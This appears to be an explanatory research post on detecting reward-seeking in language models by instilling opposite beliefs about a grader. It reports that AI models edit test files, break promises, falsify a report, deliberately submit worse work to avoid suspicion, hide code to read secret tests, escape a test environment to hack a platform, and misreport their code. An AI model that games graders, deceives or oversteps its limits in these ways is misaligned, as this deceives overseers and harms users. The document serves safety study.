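Langosco and colleagues (2022) rewarded a game-playing agent for reaching a coin that, during training, always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end of the level, because it had learned to run right. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar failure by a program for detecting pneumonia, which had learned to recognise the hospital that took the X-ray.

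### Moving the coin in a flu assistant

A developer can do something similar with health questions that were not in the policy's training data, each with one accurate and one false answer. The developer looks up the facts, asks raters which answer they prefer, and scores both answers with the reward model. Three kinds of question are useful.

| Kind of question | Raters prefer | Reward model scores higher |
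|---|---|---|
| Raters share a false belief, and the reward model has learned it | False answer | False answer |
| Raters are right, but the false answer is longer and the reward model overvalues length | Accurate answer | False answer |
| Raters share a false belief, but the accurate answer is longer | False answer | Accurate answer |

A policy that follows the facts answers all three kinds of question accurately. One that follows raters is accurate only on the second kind, and one that follows the score is accurate only on the third. Real policies will mix these behaviors, so the developer needs many questions of each kind. The developer should also check that the policy has the relevant facts, since missing knowledge could also cause a false answer.

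A policy that follows the score on all three kinds may have learned only to write long answers, as the agent learned to run right, without representing a reward model at all. Or it may have learned what graders like and use that to choose its answers. The first policy would keep writing long answers whatever it learned about graders, but the second would change its answers if it came to believe that graders now wanted short ones.

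### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reward shapes a model but need not be the model's goal. In RLHF, the score is used to adjust the policy's parameters, but the policy doesn't need the score as an input. An agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners had no notion of a grader, yet it learned to hack its reward by circling endlessly and crashing into targets for points instead of finishing the race.

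So neither a high score nor a hack shows that a model is pursuing reward, but Turner's argument doesn't rule out that some model will. Language models are trained on text about unit tests, exam marking and reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues expect training against many graders to favour policies that can work out what their grader checks, because that skill raises scores with almost any grader, while a habit of writing long answers does so only with some.

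They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. This degree can vary by task, so a model might think about graders when writing code but not when chatting. The definition covers models that seek approval for its own sake and those that seek it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification.

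### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Once training is over, a policy usually receives no score, so swapping the grader would change nothing. The developer has to change what the policy believes about the grader. ("Belief" here means information that the model can recall and act on.)

The easiest test is to put information about the grader in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account on OpenAI's alignment blog, describes a prompt that asks for a random odd number but includes a stray block of data about a grader that rewards even ones. A checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 (a copy saved partway through training) reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

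Prompts like this become less useful as models get better at recognising tests. In one transcript, a model passed a test for reward-seeking because it decided to side with users, but it did so because it thought graders would reward that.

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore instilled the beliefs by training. Their procedure has four steps.

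1. They pick a choice with no right answer. One example is whether Python code builds a list with a for-loop, which adds items one by one, or with a comprehension, which does it in a single expression.
2. They describe an imaginary world in which OpenAI's automatic grader prefers comprehensions and another authority prefers loops. A language model turns the description into thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers.
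3. They train one copy of the model to predict the text of these documents. They train a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are reversed.
4. They give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each copy uses comprehensions.

The other authority is the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership, or European Union law. European Union law serves as a control because it should matter little to a model writing code. Each copy trains on 9,200 documents, about 20 million tokens, split equally between the two authorities. The documents describe what the authorities want but never how AI models behave, because a model might imitate a description of AI behavior.

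Let R be how often a copy shows a feature f, such as comprehensions. Then

grader gap = R(grader prefers f, other prefers not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, other prefers f)

A model that sides with the grader has a positive gap, and a model that sides with the other authority has a negative one.

Instilling one belief wouldn't be enough, because a model that learns that the grader favors comprehensions may conclude that users like them too. This happened in early experiments by Højmark and colleagues, who trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents in which only EU law favored comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with EU law, so it wrote comprehensions. Putting the two authorities in direct conflict makes this inference much harder.

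Suppose we apply the method to two copies of a flu assistant. One learns that the grader rewards reassurance while the developers want accuracy, and the other learns the reverse. If the first gives falsely reassuring answers 70% of the time and the second 20%, the 50-point gap shows that the assistant is following its beliefs about the grader. If both give such answers 70% of the time, there is no gap, but the assistant still isn't following accuracy. It may have learned from ratings to reassure people, a habit this method can't detect but the three kinds of flu question might.

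Højmark and colleagues use the logarithm of the odds instead of the percentage when they average over several features. Going from 50% to 75% triples the odds, and so does going from 90% to about 96%. On this scale, a feature that was already common can still show a large change.

### Models with known loyalties

Nobody knows in advance what an ordinary model follows, so Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to follow a chosen authority. They used three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. When asked directly whom they served, the three versions named the intended authority on 99%, 82% and 94% of questions, respectively.

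On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. For example, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points. On three other sets of coding tasks, the method was again right for the grader and leadership versions, but the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the method. They say the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and that the training to please users had worked least well. Both points are plausible, and the version trained to please users did lean less towards the grader than the original. But a researcher who didn't know how that version was trained would have concluded from three of the four sets of tasks that it put graders slightly ahead of users. The change in the gap between graders and users from one version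 of a model to another is better evidence than the gap in a single version, because if the grader documents happen to be more convincing than the others, that affects both versions.

The documents also weakened the preference they were supposed to measure. In separate scenarios with conflicting instructions, the three versions sided with their chosen authority about 70% of the time before training on the documents and 37% to 46% afterwards. They still favoured it about three times as often as either of the others.

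### Quotation marks and broken promises

The main experiment used four checkpoints from an o3 training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues tested three features of coding style: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors gracefully or stopping at once. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every combination of feature, pair of authorities, and direction.

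Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints hadn't just become more responsive to authorities in general. The grader's gap clearly grew on the short Python tasks and on a task about promises. It grew less on a set of ethical dilemmas and a set of longer programming exercises, where the change was uncertain or slightly negative for some pairs of authorities. Højmark and colleagues don't know why, but the models may have thought less about graders on those two sets or recalled the documents less often.

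A preference for double quotation marks harms no one, so the researchers also tested honesty. In the task about promises, the model can finish a programming job only with a certain editing tool, but to get access it must promise a supervisor never to use the tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

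| Checkpoint of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the early checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded completion, its odds of breaking the promise roughly doubled. For the late checkpoint, this belief multiplied the odds by 68. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model had to falsify a regulatory report to avoid bad consequences.

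Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise almost as often as it did in the 87% condition. Learning that the grader rewarded completion therefore changed little, perhaps because months of graded tasks had already taught the model this. The difference between the conditions came mainly from learning that the grader rewarded honesty, which made the model break its promise less often. The documents in that condition also described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the task finished, so a model that followed the leadership would have broken its promise more often.

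Both sets of documents reduced the early checkpoint's promise-breaking to well below its original level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made both copies more honest. If an effect is the same in both copies, it doesn't change the gap between them.

### Models trained to cheat

Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, supplied two models it had trained on programming tasks scored by unit tests. Both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. A model could learn to do this without any idea of a grader, just as the boat learned to go in circles.

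Højmark and colleagues compared each trained model with its original version, using comprehensions and loops in short Python tasks. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents contained nothing about test files, so the models had learned something broader than how to edit them. Redwood's staff separately had the impression that gpt-oss-120b took to reward-seeking faster and more openly than Kimi did, which fits this difference.

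The 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b show that sensitivity to the grader wasn't confined to experimental checkpoints or models deliberately taught to cheat.

### How far the test can be trusted

The late checkpoint had received no safety training, so it had little reason to follow the wishes of OpenAI's leadership. It is also rather hard to believe that the leadership would issue policies on quotation marks, as the documents claim. The gap therefore compares the grader only with these authorities as these documents describe them. Another authority, such as OpenAI's published specification for its models, might have influenced the checkpoint more than the grader did.

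A model might also follow the grader because it thinks the grader is the better guide to what its developers really want. An employee whose managers praise honesty but pay bonuses only for sales could similarly conclude that the managers really want sales. At least one transcript counts against this reading. In it, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken promise as a failure. It called its own plan "explicit deception" and went ahead because it expected graders to check whether the tests passed. But Højmark and colleagues chose that transcript as an illustration, so we can't infer from it how often the model reasoned like this.

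Later checkpoints might have been better at learning from the documents, or might have reasoned for longer and so had more chances to remember them. Højmark and colleagues examined these and several other explanations, and found that none adequately accounted for the growth. They trained only one copy for each condition. When they repeated one condition five times with a smaller model and an earlier recipe, the results varied by four to six points. That understates the real variation, because any two runs shared more than four-fifths of their documents, but the variation could be several times larger and still be well below the 78-point gap.

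A small gap is harder to interpret. In a new model, it could mean that the model doesn't seek reward or that it doesn't reliably use the beliefs taught by the documents. The researchers had to adjust their recipe repeatedly to get models to use the new beliefs reliably, and some models could still answer questions about the documents but didn't recall them during a task. More capable models may also notice that someone has implanted a false belief and hide how they would have acted on it. The evidence that training increases reward-seeking comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, so it doesn't establish that a chatbot giving advice about flu has a similar gap.

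### Written and unwritten thoughts about graders

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought, which developers can read. Højmark and colleagues collect several examples from system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Early snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 guessed what a grader would check and adapted their output to it. Claude Mythos Preview obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

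This is direct evidence that such reasoning occurs, but counting it would underestimate how often models aim their actions at the grader. On tasks designed to bring this out, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts they aimed at the grader without mentioning it. A model may also think about its grader and then ignore it.

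Some actions can indicate whether a model follows the concept or its grader, even without a record of the model's reasoning. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, the evaluation group METR found that the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about secret tests. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in search of the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. It is hard to explain behaviour like this as a slightly flawed habit of writing good code.

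Researchers can also look in a model's activations for reasoning it doesn't write down. Anthropic used a monitor and found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it. In Claude Fable 5, such unwritten reasoning became more common as training went on. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the representation of a grader in the activations, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

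That last experiment is the most informative because, like the test Williams proposes, it changes a representation to see whether the model uses it. But Anthropic described the effects as mostly superficial, such as fewer of the habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and most of the awareness as a passive expectation of being graded. These effects are much weaker than the broken promises, and they come from a different model and method. They suggest that a policy can follow its grader in presentation without following it in everything.

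### When learning to hack spreads

In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models which learned to hack their rewards during training also misbehaved in situations unlike those they had trained on. We wouldn't expect this from a model that had learned only how to fool one set of tests. Højmark and colleagues interpret the wider misbehaviour as a sign that such models come to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task. InternetUA mentions an August 2026 Anthropic study that also found that cheating in training led to more serious misbehaviour.

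Later work on preventing the spread points to a second explanation. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that it may hack, or even that it should, and then leave the instruction out when people use the model. The model still hacks in training and earns the same reward, but less misbehaviour spreads to other situations, so reward alone can't be what makes it spread. Whether the hack went against what people wanted also seems to matter. A model that hacks without permission may be learning to disregard people's wishes, which it wouldn't learn from hacking on request.

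The remedy is only partial. Dubiński and colleagues warned in 2026 that common interventions of this kind can hide the misbehaviour instead of removing it, so that it returns when something in the prompt triggers it. A developer who tests only ordinary prompts might conclude that the problem is gone.

Cheating can also spread without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that were built on six leading models and could see their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no earlier submissions to look at, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

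Vaid also changed only the label on a teammate's cheat. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labelled as accepted, as reward-seekers would. But most also copied it when it was labelled as rejected, which makes little sense if they only wanted the grader's approval. Some may have hoped to pass the check their teammate had failed. Others may have just been following an example, in which case they were targeting neither the intended task nor the grader.

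### Lower cheating rates

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published results suggesting that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic rarely cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's figures with others that InternetUA reports from the same test.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
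|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The differences are far too large to be noise, but they are mainly between developers, so they don't establish that cheating is declining everywhere. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. Rates also depend heavily on the tasks. On *Reward Hacking Benchmark*,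 rates for 13 models ranged from 0% to 13.9%, and the model at 0% was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is much older than any model in the table.

An average can also hide which scenarios the cheating happens in. If a model cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, its average rate would be 0.8%. Gray Swan also counts behavior other than attempts to fool a grader. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Its users wouldn't want that, but the agent might have been careless rather than trying to get a higher score.

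The more important limitation is that a cheating rate measures behaviour, which can improve without any change in the model's target. A model whose target is doing the task properly won't cheat, and neither will one whose target is reward if it predicts that graders will catch and penalise cheating. If developers respond to reward hacking by building better graders, they may get more models of either kind.

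In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a honeypot, a task with a deliberately obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one sentence to the prompt describing the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

A reward-seeker that expected the benchmark to penalise cheating would react as Fable 5.2 did, but so might a model that took the sentence as a hint that people would mind a shortcut here. The experiment has the same weakness as instilling a single belief, because the sentence could change both what the model expects the grader to reward and what it thinks people want. It also covers only one honeypot, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

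The same article shows why low cheating rates need a close look. Over a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although Gray Swan had found no difference between them. In the runs that the grader marked as cheating, Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers in its own code, in ways that changed what the solution did. When peralice first read these runs, they looked like grader mistakes. Fable 5.2 also exploited a known flaw in the scoring of an ordinary programming task. A person or an automatic check can easily miss cheating that consists of a slightly false description, or cheating that the model never reasons about. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026), the UK institute found that models often didn't discuss their cheating in their chain of thought.

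Anthropic's measurements also suggest that these models behave with tests in mind. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) recounts that Anthropic examined the activations of Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the evidence connected awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the choices would have differed without that awareness. Without such an estimate, we can't tell whether the model was hiding something or, for example, only remarking that the situation looked artificial.

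Højmark and colleagues did not test any of the models in the table. If GPT-6.2 Astra's choices stayed the same when it acquired opposite beliefs about its grader, its 0.8% rate would be good evidence that its honesty doesn't depend on being graded. If its choices followed those beliefs, the low rate would last only as long as the model believed that graders penalise cheating.
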